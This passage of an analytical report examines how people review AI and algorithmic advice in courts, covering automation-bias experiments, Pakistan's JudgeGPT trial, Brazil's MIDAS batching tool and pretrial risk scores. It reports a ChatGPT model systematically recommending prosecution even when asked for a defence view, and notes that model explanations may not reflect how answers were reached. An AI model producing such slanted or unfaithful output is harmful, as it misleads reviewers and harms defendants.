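In several experiments that Worledge and colleagues review, people accepted more of a system's wrong answers when it explained its recommendation in free text or showed which parts of the input had influenced it. Many designers assume the opposite, that explanations help people spot errors, and the investigators whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed wanted AI tools to justify their output. A language model's explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. Explanations that let people check the recommendation against evidence had better results and could reduce over-reliance.

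The Default Assistant follows the second approach, but the trial can't show that its citations made the difference, because one group had recommendations, explanations and citations while the other had none of them. Isolating the effect of the citations would require a third group that saw the recommendations without the citations. It would also help to know how often students opened the cited page, since a citation that nobody opens might only make a wrong answer look well supported.

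The form of AI help can affect how fast people work even when the AI makes no recommendation. In an experiment reported by Nielsen (2025), law students worked with AI summaries, AI highlighting, both or neither. Highlighting made them faster. Summaries alone made no measurable difference, and adding them to highlighting reduced the gain. According to Worledge and colleagues, an earlier publication by Nielsen's team reported that, among 206 students reading legal complaints, highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality.

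One likely reason is that highlighting sends readers to the source, while a summary gives them a second text to check. This is encouraging for the Turin proposal, which highlights the passages behind each suggested offence. But the benefit was speed, and highlighting doesn't help with passages the software missed.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's view

Designers can also choose when the suggestion appears. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI in its two experiments was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong.

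In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. The supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The other group gave their own verdict first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Everyone could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

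On the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong rating gave the verdict that the testimony supported, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. After the first group saw the rating and had to confirm or change their verdict, their share of correct answers fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step.

Of the 150 participants, only 25 ended the confirm-or-change step with the AI's wrong answer, and 58 ended it with the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. An office that counted overrides would report that 83% of reviewers had rejected a wrong suggestion, although only 39% had reached the right answer. Two of the seven witness statements were somewhat ambiguous, so "medium" may sometimes have been a reasonable choice.

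The second experiment, with 260 Spanish-speaking participants, removed the ambiguous statements. The AI was wrong about three of the nine cases. This time, participants gave their own verdicts on a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, those who judged before seeing the AI's view put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw it first. When the testimony pointed to guilt and the AI wrongly suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The advantage of judging first disappeared again at the confirm-or-change step, where 31.3% of those who judged first were right about all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

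In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw the AI's rating first got both of the other cases right, where the rating was correct, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. The second experiment found no significant difference, so the harm from hiding the AI's view at the start is uncertain but may be small.

Compliance was low in Agudo and colleagues' experiments. They contrast this with Catalonia, where officials disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. But like Anna's and Bruno's acceptance rates, that figure covers both right and wrong ratings, so it can't show how often officials follow the tool's errors.

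These results suggest that hiding the ranked list until the clerk has chosen a label may not be enough for the Turin office. The clerk's first choice would be more independent, but the clerk might abandon it on seeing a wrong suggestion. The office would also need to store that first choice and have someone else review disagreements. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which the person decides first, the AI provides a second opinion, and a third party makes the final decision.

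This could be practical. Suppose that clerks mislabel 3% of reports, the software mislabels 5%, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on about 42 of the 540 daily reports, and a prosecutor could read those. Both would be wrong on fewer than one report a day. These error rates are invented, and the estimate of shared errors is optimistic because both the clerk and the software are likely to mislabel a confusing complaint.

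*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI answers instead of showing people the AI's advice. Part of its evidence comes from an experiment in which laypeople predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. The analysis used only people who had made a prediction before seeing the model's. The model was right in 67% of the cases. Combining answers by formula suits predictions of this kind, but it suits legal decisions less well because an official would have to sign and explain the formula's result.

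### Experiments with judges and prosecutors

The participants in all these experiments were students or laypeople. Controlled studies of the officials themselves are scarce. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports one, a field trial of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for Pakistan's trial courts.

Liu and Li tested the Shenzhen sequence, in which the model writes reasons for a decision the judge has already made, in an experiment with real judges. They expected this order to reinforce what the judge already believed and so amplify errors and biases. The results were mixed and did not settle whether it does.

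Ramos Maqueda (2025) registered an experiment with Czech prosecutors, *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*. The plan was to invite all 1,250 active prosecutors and 80 trainees to recommend sentences in two hypothetical theft cases. Between 200 and 250 were expected to finish. One group would see no risk score. A second would see a score and be told that only prosecutors had access to it. A third would see the score and be told that it was also in the court file, where the judge could read it. The registry entry lists no results.

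The comparison between the second and third groups is unusually relevant to accountability. Both groups see the same score, so if prosecutors follow it more closely when the judge can also see it, they may be protecting themselves from criticism and not just trusting the tool. The experiment doesn't test whether prosecutors notice a wrong score, because the registered plan doesn't vary whether the score is right.

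That question matters because an AI's errors can favour the outcome that the reviewer's job is to pursue. For *Hiding in Plain Sight*, researchers had a widely used ChatGPT model write more than 140,000 legal memos based on real police reports of common low-level offences. The model systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal, when the report showed clear constitutional violations, or when the researchers asked for a defence perspective. The experiment tested the memos, not prosecutors' review of them. A prosecutor might find such a memo harder to correct than a wrong date in a debt file, because it recommends what prosecutors do every day and supports the recommendation with real facts.

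Lay decision-makers may be no warier of an AI than of a judge. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked about 3,500 Japanese adults to act as jurors in murder cases, with conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI. Mitigating circumstances changed the sentences people chose. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, which reanalysed the data, found that it made no significant difference whether a recommendation came from the judge or the AI. Neither recommendation was a planted error, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether jurors would notice one.

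### What nobody in the laboratory had to answer for

The students in the Stanford trial each received a $100 gift card and a free dinner. None of them signed a judgment, explained it to a debtor or faced an appeal. The trial bears mainly on one of the four conditions for professional accountability, whether the reviewer exercised judgment. It measures this only through correct answers, so a student who guesses the right answer gets the same score as one who finds it by reading the whole file.

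Being held responsible could lead reviewers to catch more errors or fewer. An attorney whose name is on the file may open more of the cited pages, but may also find it safer to agree with the software, because an error made on its advice is easier to excuse than one made against it. Wu and Lin saw signs of the second effect in their fieldwork on Chinese criminal courts, where the system's complexity made it easy to pass the blame for a wrong sentence between the developer, the algorithm, the prosecutor and the judge. An experiment could test this by telling half of the reviewers that they will have to defend their decisions before a judge, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

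Public opinion is unlikely to show courts whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed the difference overall, though only partly for some groups, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation. A court could therefore win public acceptance for an approval step that catches almost no mistakes.

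## Field trials: AI assistants in working courts

About half of Pakistan's trial judges have taken part in a field trial of an AI assistant for real cases. Unlike the students in laboratory experiments, they had to sign their rulings. Mehmood and colleagues built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with the country's judiciary, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. Their main finding is that courts resolved more cases. The record of what judges typed into the tool is more useful for assessing accountability, because some of them asked it to decide the case.

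### How JudgeGPT finds and cites rulings

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches Pakistani law before it answers. The researchers loaded it with 128,292 rulings and 943 statutes, cut into passages of several hundred words. When a judge asks a question, the software chooses search terms, ranks the passages by how well their words match those terms, and adds the top ten to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes, and the judge can open each one to read the source passage.

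The developers instructed the model to cite only cases that the search supplied, which is a weaker safeguard than checking its output. Mehmood and colleagues describe no automatic check of quotations like the Default Assistant's. *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University republished, quotes Ash's view that a search tool prevents invented cases better than a more intelligent model does. It also notes that the researchers report no figures on how often JudgeGPT invents things.

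A real footnote can mislead too, because the passage it cites may record the losing party's argument. A keyword search can also miss a precedent that uses different words, and its results depend on how the judge phrases the question. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for precedents for dismissing an application for an injunction. A search on those words will probably favour rulings that dismissed such applications, so a judge could open all ten passages and still miss the best authority for granting one.

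To use JudgeGPT's text in a ruling, a judge copies it from the chat window. The platform has no accept or reject button and doesn't record which parts the judge used or changed.

### Who got the tool and who got the training

The trial had 1,559 judges in three groups. The largest group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, which included six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom and practical assignments. The lecturers warned about invented citations and told judges to verify answers against the sources. Another 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took the general course but did not receive JudgeGPT.

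The targeted course greatly increased judges' use of the assistant. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had taken it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Those who had taken the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts.

The groups are less comparable than they would have been if all the judges had been randomly assigned together. In the trial's registered design, Mehmood and colleagues explain that 979 judges signed up first. In February 2024, the researchers randomly gave 487 of them the tool and the targeted course, and the other 492 had to wait until September for both. Another 580 judges signed up later, and only they could be assigned to any of the three groups. The early volunteers rated their own legal research skills higher, at about 6.7 out of 10 compared with 6.2 for the later ones.

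This affects the paper's comparison of all 1,197 judges with the 182 who had no access. In that comparison, the tool and targeted course raised the share of judges who say they use AI frequently by about 14 percentage points. Among the later volunteers alone, the increase was about 8 points, which could be due to chance.

### The rise in resolved cases

Pakistan's court statistics list resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the tool and the targeted course in March 2024. In the median district this share was about a fifth, and the estimated effect was 1,848 extra resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The estimate leaves out the 180 judges who took the general course, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training.

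The estimate implies a very large effect on each trained judge. If a fifth of the judges raise a district's output by 6.3%, each of them must be resolving about a third more cases, which the paper puts at 38.5 extra cases a month. But judges sent only about 21 prompts a month per account from April to August 2024, according to the platform's usage figures. To explain the effect, each prompt would have had to produce nearly two extra resolved cases. The course may have improved judges' work in other ways, and some judges may have used other AI tools. The 492 waiting judges also had access from September, and districts with many early users probably had many waiting judges too, which could inflate the estimate.

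The result also calls for caution because the statistics cover only one year after the trial began, and the national total of closed cases varies widely, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. The paper's summary table lists the share of trained judges in a district as averaging 1.68 and reaching 48, although a share can't exceed 1. This may only be a labelling mistake, but if the analysis used those values, a few districts could account for much of the result. The increase did remain when the researchers left out one region at a time.

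In November 2024, the researchers removed case disposal rates from the outcomes named in their summary on the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials. They say that the administrative data weren't available when they registered the trial. The change leaves the result less protected against selective reporting than a fixed plan would have, though it isn't a sign of bad faith, because the number of resolved cases is an obvious outcome to measure. David Autor, an MIT economist quoted in the Telkom University reprint, considers the 6.3% increase credible and expects it to grow as judges use the tool more.

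### Why appeals are a weak measure

Faster work could mean worse rulings, so Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The rate fell by less than 1% in districts where more judges were trained, and the drop was not statistically significant in some of the paper's tests.

These are appeals within the district courts, heard by a different judge from the one who decided the case. The researchers couldn't yet examine High Court review or count how many rulings were reversed, because such cases can take years. Without a count of reversals, the appeals show that someone was dissatisfied but not whether another court found a mistake.

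The appeal rate can also hide a change in the mix of cases courts resolve. An average district with 29,200 resolved cases would have about 565 appeals. With the extra 1,848 cases and the slightly lower rate, it would have about 595. The extra cases could account for the 30 additional appeals if they were appealed at close to the normal rate. But if the extra cases were simple ones that nobody appealed, the 30 would come from the ordinary caseload, where appeals would have risen by about 5%.

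The judges in the trial gave informed consent, but the paper doesn't describe any notice to the parties, who may not have known that AI was involved.

Even perfect data on reversals would not reveal failures of accountability that lead to correct rulings. Suppose a judge gives JudgeGPT the facts, asks who should win and copies the answer without thinking about it. The judge has not exercised any judgment, but if the answer is correct, the losing party may have no grounds for appeal.

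### Comparing rulings before and after

Pakistan doesn't systematically digitise trial court rulings, so the researchers collected about 4,000 of them from participating judges as part of the courses. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, compare pairs of rulings by the same judge, one from before the training and one from after it. Assessing clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning, the model rated the later ruling higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without access.

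Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked this method on 90 pairs without knowing which ruling came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). Random choices would agree half the time.

The improvement is less certain than it appears from the percentages. It is statistically significant only by a loose standard, and part of the gap comes from the comparison group, whose later rulings were rated worse than its earlier ones. Judges may also have chosen to submit rulings they were proud of. A language model may give higher ratings to prose that another language model helped write, and the trained judges' later rulings contained more text that a detection tool classified as AI-generated.

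The lawyers' check reduces that last worry, but the lawyers too received only the two rulings, not the case files. They could have preferred a well-organised judgment that omitted a witness to a clumsy one that discussed every witness. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, objects more broadly in the Telkom University reprint. He accepts that the judges handled more cases more quickly, but doubts that the trial shows any improvement in the quality of justice.

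### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

JudgeGPT's logs contain judges' actual requests, so they don't depend on what judges remember and are willing to admit, as surveys do. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to identify the judge's main intention in each conversation from the prompts. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges sought information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted the tool to carry it out. In another fifth, the judge left the substance to the tool (substantive delegation).

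The paper also reports averages across 805 judges, so that heavy users don't dominate. These are slightly different from the shares of all prompts.

| Intention | Example of a request | Average share per judge |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | Explain the limitation period for a type of application | 55% |
| Carrying out the judge's decision | Draft an order for an acquittal the judge has decided on | 17% |
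| Substantive delegation | Say whether the accused in a smuggling case should get bail | 18% |
| Seeking feedback | Check whether the reasoning in a draft is sound | 4% |
| Unclear | A prompt too short to classify | 2% |

The second and third rows separate judges who delegated only the drafting from those who also delegated some of the judgment. A reader couldn't tell the two groups apart from the finished ruling.

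In one of the paper's sample prompts, a judge describes a dispute between two brothers over a business. One says the business belonged to their late father and wants an account of its finances. The other says their father owned only the land and claims to have set up the business himself. The judge asks, "what should be the fate of case?" The answer depends on which brother's evidence is more convincing, but the prompt includes none. JudgeGPT could set out the law on business accounts between heirs, but it has no basis for deciding which brother to believe.

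Substantive delegation in nearly a fifth of conversations is a lot for a tool with this much power over people's lives. Judges and a small number of other users had about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT between March 2024 and May 2026. If 18% of these involved substantive delegation, the total would be roughly 24,000. The share also varied widely between judges. The median was 12.5%, and at least one judge delegated in every conversation, though a judge with only one or two conversations could easily reach 100%.

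The figure doesn't measure how many rulings AI decided, and the logs can't show how often judges rejected JudgeGPT's answers. The classifying model processed the prompts but not the replies, and nobody matched the conversations to the final judgments. The judge in the brothers' case may have already reached a view and wanted to test it, or may have read the answer and rejected it.

The figure for delegation could also be too low. A judge can ask a seemingly abstract question about the one point that decides a case, and the model will classify it as seeking information. A judge can also get a decision from ChatGPT and then ask JudgeGPT to write it up, and that prompt will look as if the judge made the decision. The researchers had lawyers check the model's ratings of writing quality, but they describe no similar check of how it classified the prompts.

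The paper doesn't report how often judges opened the footnotes. Those clicks would be easy to count and would be a better measure of their checking than the number of logins.

The tool could do more to discourage judges from delegating decisions to it. Its published instructions describe a helpful assistant for all of a judge's work, including drafting, and do not forbid it to decide cases. When a judge asks who should win, the software could first prompt the judge to enter a provisional view. An appeal court or researcher could later compare that view with the ruling.

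### What the training changed

The targeted course moved judges towards tasks that the researchers consider safer. Compared with judges who had JudgeGPT and the general course, judges who took the targeted course used JudgeGPT more to improve their own text and summarise documents, and less for open legal questions that weren't tied to a particular statute or precedent. The lecturers had warned that the model was especially likely to invent answers to such questions.

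Summarising is less safe than this ranking implies, because a summary can omit the passage that matters. In the Telkom University reprint, one participating judge says JudgeGPT can reduce a ten-page precedent to its "crux" in seconds, but this saves time only if the judge doesn't go on to read the full precedent.

The effect on delegation is harder to establish. Mehmood and colleagues interpret Figure A7 in the paper's appendix, which compares judges' intentions across the groups, as showing that targeted training made judges more confident about deciding for themselves and having the AI implement the decision. They don't say in the text that substantive delegation fell. The IEEE Spectrum article reports that training lowered the share of inappropriate delegation. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes the change as judges deciding more cases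 themselves and using AI to write up their reasoning. The rise in tasks the judge had already decided could have come from fewer requests for information, with delegation unchanged.

The figure's caption is somewhat confusing because it names the control group as the basis for comparison, but those judges had no JudgeGPT account and couldn't have sent any prompts. The comparison is presumably with the judges who had the tool and the general course, as in the paper's figure on tasks.

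Trained judges used the tool so much more that a smaller share of delegation wouldn't necessarily mean less delegation overall. For example, a judge with the general course who sends 50 prompts and delegates in 40% of them delegates 20 times. A judge with targeted training who sends 200 prompts and delegates in 18% of them delegates 36 times, even though the share is less than half as large. To find out whether training protects litigants, a court should count delegated decisions per 100 rulings, which would require linking the logs to cases.

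### Volunteers and judges who already used AI

All the judges in the trial had volunteered, so they may have been more interested in technology than their colleagues, or more willing to spend their own time learning to use the tool carefully. If a court made the tool compulsory, reluctant judges might ignore it, and overworked judges might delegate more to it than the volunteers did.

Many judges without JudgeGPT were also using AI. In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The detection tool classified about 15% of the text in the control group's rulings as AI-generated, although such tools make mistakes. The comparisons of surveys and writing therefore show the effect of adding an official tool to existing AI use, rather than the difference between AI-assisted judges and judges who use no AI.

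This strengthens the case for an official tool. A judge who uses a private ChatGPT account leaves no record that the court can readily examine, whereas JudgeGPT stores conversations on a platform built for the judiciary. Without those records, nobody would know that about a fifth of the requests were substantive delegation. The researchers warn against using performance data to punish judges. Close monitoring of prompts could also drive judges back to their private accounts.

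### Similar rulings in batches

A pilot in Fortaleza, Brazil, tested a much narrower tool. After a judge rules, a clerk often has to prepare a document that puts the ruling into effect, such as a summons, a notification or an order to seize assets. A central office prepares these documents for 104 judicial units and produced more than 8 million in 2024. Its software, MIDAS, is unrelated to the Michigan fraud system of the same name.

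*AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) describes how MIDAS compares the text of rulings waiting for a clerk and groups similar ones. A group might contain ten orders to summon defendants in debt cases, with different names, addresses and amounts but almost identical wording. The clerk works out once what the orders require, then produces all ten summonses together and fills in the individual details.

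The pilot ran from 30 June to 14 August 2025 with 62 clerks. Thirty-seven used MIDAS for some or all of their work, and the other 25 handled rulings one at a time. The MIDAS clerks produced about 10 more documents a day, an increase of 37%. The researchers estimate the time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12.

Pierri and colleagues used a script to randomly take some rulings out of each MIDAS group and send them to the clerks who worked individually. This should have made the work similar, but urgent rulings couldn't wait for a group to form and mostly went to the individual clerks. Urgent rulings made up 44% of those clerks' documents and only 2% of the others'. The estimated gain stayed at about 10 documents a day after the researchers adjusted for urgency and type of ruling, but some of it could still reflect differences between the clerks, who weren't assigned at random.

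Clerks produced more with MIDAS, but rulings without urgent priority took longer to process. The median time until the clerk produced the document was six days with MIDAS and two days without it. A likely reason is that clerks waited for similar rulings to accumulate, though the two sets of rulings weren't identical.

### What batch approval does to individual attention

The pilot didn't measure errors, and Pierri and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether quality changed. They argue that a mistake by MIDAS wouldn't directly affect the parties' rights, because bad grouping only wastes time and the clerk remains in control. In their view, the clerk analyses the rulings just as carefully and only skips needless repetition.

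That argument works if the clerk notices every ruling that doesn't belong in the group. But repeating the work for each ruling also made the clerk open each one separately. Suppose nine orders in a group give the defendant 15 days to respond and the tenth gives five. A clerk who reads only the first order and prepares ten identical summonses will give the tenth defendant the wrong deadline. Pierri and colleagues explain that procedural deadlines start to run once a party has received the summons, so that defendant could lose the chance to reply.

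A spot check is unlikely to solve the problem. If one ruling in a group of ten differs from the rest, a clerk who opens three at random has a 30% chance of finding it, and would have to open nine to reach 90%. Spot checks work much better when the clerk has chosen the wrong document for the whole group, since opening any of the ten rulings could reveal the mistake. That mistake also does more damage in a batch, because it affects ten cases at once.

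The software could mark the words that differ between each ruling and the rest of its group. The clerk would then check ten short sets of differences and could remove any ruling that needs separate treatment. The log should record whether the clerk opened or removed each ruling, so that one click doesn't appear as ten individual reviews.

The pilot's design could also help detect errors. Some rulings from each group went to clerks who read them individually, and the court's database records which type of document each clerk produced. If the researchers also recorded which group each ruling came from, they could look for groups where the individual clerks and the batch clerks chose different documents. A reviewer could then read those rulings to see who was right. This wouldn't catch a wrong name or deadline in the correct type of document, so someone would also have to reread a random sample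 in full.

The court plans a randomised trial across the state of Ceará that will include MIDAS and a tool that helps judges draft decisions. Pierri and colleagues want future research to examine whether the extra speed reduces quality and whether the backlog simply moves to the judges. If both tools are used together, a judge could approve a drafted decision and a clerk could put it into effect in a batch the same day, without either having read the case closely.

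## Court records: how judges respond to risk scores

Judges received algorithmic advice long before they had chatbots. In many American courts, this advice is a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a new offence or miss a court date. The judge decides whether to follow it, and the court later learns whether many of the defendants did either. Risk scores are therefore the longest record we have of officials accepting and overriding an algorithm.

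Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research and separately ask whether the score predicts what it is meant to predict, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next, because judges may ignore an accurate score or override it in the wrong cases.

Most of these tools are simple formulas, and they predict moderately well. In studies of six pretrial tools, a defendant who got into trouble after release had a higher score than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparisons with human judges have mixed results. The most optimistic, a 2018 simulation, estimated that a machine-learning model making the release decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. But judges still make the decisions,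 so the scores' effect on those decisions matters most in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Early evaluations often compared courts before and after they adopted a risk score. A 2019 review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. However, the county had changed other policies along with the score, which makes the score's effect hard to isolate.

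### The same score in two places

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided that problem. Court commissioners there decide shortly after an arrest whether to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to give separate scores for the risk of a new offence, a new violent offence and a missed court date, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. As *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains, staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number was even. The researchers therefore knew what the tool would have recommended even in cases where the commissioner did not see the printout.

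*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by only about six percentage points. An ordinary log would show only the 76%, which would make the score look more influential than it was.

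*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial of the same tool, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges decided from paper files without a hearing. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history they chose to look up, but no argument from the defence. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares in the two papers. "Release" means release without cash bail.

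| | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matches the advice | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail where the advice was release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Release where the advice was stricter | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

Showing the score raised agreement with it by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. But Dane County's commissioners mostly released people when they departed from the score, while Utah's judges mostly imposed bail. An override rate therefore depends heavily on how strict local judges already were and on how the local formula turns scores into advice.

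Officials can also think carefully before accepting the advice. At a Dane County hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail for a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date, while the defence asked for his release. After hearing both sides, the official in charge called it "a close call" and used the score to resolve his doubt, releasing the man.

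### Did the score improve the decisions?

Judging an override requires knowing what a person who got cash bail would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and some unknown number of them would stay out of trouble if released. Apart from chance, that number is the same in both groups. If commissioners release 600 of the people who would stay out of trouble when they don't have the score, and 620 when they do, then they impose unnecessary bail on 20 fewer people with the score, whatever the unknown number is.

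With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the commissioners' error rate when they saw the score. The commissioners also didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Dane County's commissioners often overrode the tool, and following it every time would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

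*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the trial's final results. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new offences, 45% were released without cash bail when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Yet among all defendants, 28% of those whose scores the commissioner had were arrested or cited for a new offence, compared with 27% of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure or in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

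Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the arrest rate didn't change. The tool was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail may have had little effect. They estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the score changed 6% of decisions and bail made a difference for 5% of those people, about three defendants in 1,000 would have behaved differently. A trial of this size couldn't detect an effect that small, so the unchanged arrest rate is weak evidence of how carefully commissioners used the score.

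When Utah judges had the score and set cash bail for people the tool would have released, 14.8% of those people were rearrested within two years. The rate was 11.8% when the judge and the tool both favoured release and 23.9% when both were stricter. The 14.8% rate is closer to the rate for people both considered safe, which suggests that many of the judges' overrides were unnecessary. But bail may have kept some people in jail or changed their behaviour, so the rates alone can't show whether the overrides were needed.

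Imai and colleagues also question what makes a decision correct. Some defendants would reoffend whether or not the judge imposed bail, and others wouldn't reoffend in either case. Bail prevents some people from reoffending but leads others to reoffend, for example if they lose their job because they were jailed. A risk score estimates only what happens after release, so it can't show whether bail would stop a particular person from reoffending. A judge who refuses to impose bail on a high-risk defendant may therefore be right even if the defendant later reoffends.

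### When Virginia brought scores into sentencing

Virginia, whose legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often did not follow its advice to divert people from prison, and that the tool's influence declined over time. In a simulation, always following the advice would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, but slightly more reoffending.

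That simulation assumed that prisoners, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people because of dangers that the score left out, more prisoners would have reoffended than the simulation predicted.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the decline should ease fears of automation bias. It is evidence against the idea that judges inevitably defer more as they get used to a tool. But the decline alone can't show whether judges learned where the tool was weak or went back to their old habits. Virginia's experience also suggests that a legislature can't guarantee its policy will be carried out just by giving judges a score.

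### Rare overrides in Catalan prisons

The record is very different in Catalonia, where RisCanvi risk ratings inform decisions on temporary leave, transfers and parole. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators use the system every day. They interview inmates and enter their assessments of up to 43 risk factors. About 100 of them act as validators, who confirm or change the resulting risk level. A Catalan justice department official said the validators' level matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases, which fits the 3.2% disagreement rate that Agudo and colleagues cite.

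The Catalan figures cover prison professionals, so they don't show how judges respond to scores. Some of the agreement also results from how the score is produced. Wisconsin's clerks calculated the score from records, whereas Catalan staff supply their own judgments about the inmate, and their colleagues then check the result. If an interviewer misjudges someone, the mistake may affect both the score and the colleague's check.

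Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, reports error rates that can be used to estimate how many mistakes the validators could be correcting. On the full version of RisCanvi, 72% of the people who later reoffended violently did not have a high rating, and 10% of those who didn't reoffend did have one. In a group of 1,000 inmates of whom 50 will reoffend violently, close to the 5% rate the audit mentions, RisCanvi would fail to rate about 36 of those 50 as high risk and would wrongly rate 94 of the other 950 as high risk, for a total of 130 errors. If validators changed 32 ratings and every change was a correction, 98 errors would remain.

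This calculation counts a medium rating as a miss, although that rating can still lead to supervision or treatment. Validators also couldn't know in advance who would reoffend, so the remaining errors don't prove they were careless. But validators who change 3% of ratings can correct errors in at most 3% of cases, however carefully they read.

In the same example, 94 of the 108 people who received a high rating would not reoffend violently, so a high rating deserves caution. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), by a University of Valencia team that Martínez Garay led, similarly concludes that RisCanvi identifies low-risk inmates fairly well but produces many false alarms at the high end. The team considers it reasonable to relax conditions for people with low ratings but not to tighten them automatically for people with high ones. It found that prosecutors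 nonetheless give great weight to high and medium ratings when courts review prison decisions.

AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate would find it very hard to appeal the score, because judges regard the prison administration as the real decision-maker. The validator's approval can therefore protect a score from challenge even when the validator changed nothing.

In a socio-legal article, Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias leads professionals to set aside their own judgment when they use RisCanvi and a similar police tool. The low disagreement rate is consistent with this claim but can't prove it. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants, including RisCanvi professionals, moved their predictions towards those of a machine-learning version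 of the tool and became somewhat more accurate. Some deference may therefore be justified. The professionals opposed full automation but valued the tool for training and for checking difficult cases.

Override rates also leave out people who have no current score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 lacked a valid assessment at the time, because they had never been assessed or their assessment was more than six months old.

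### Telling good overrides from bad ones

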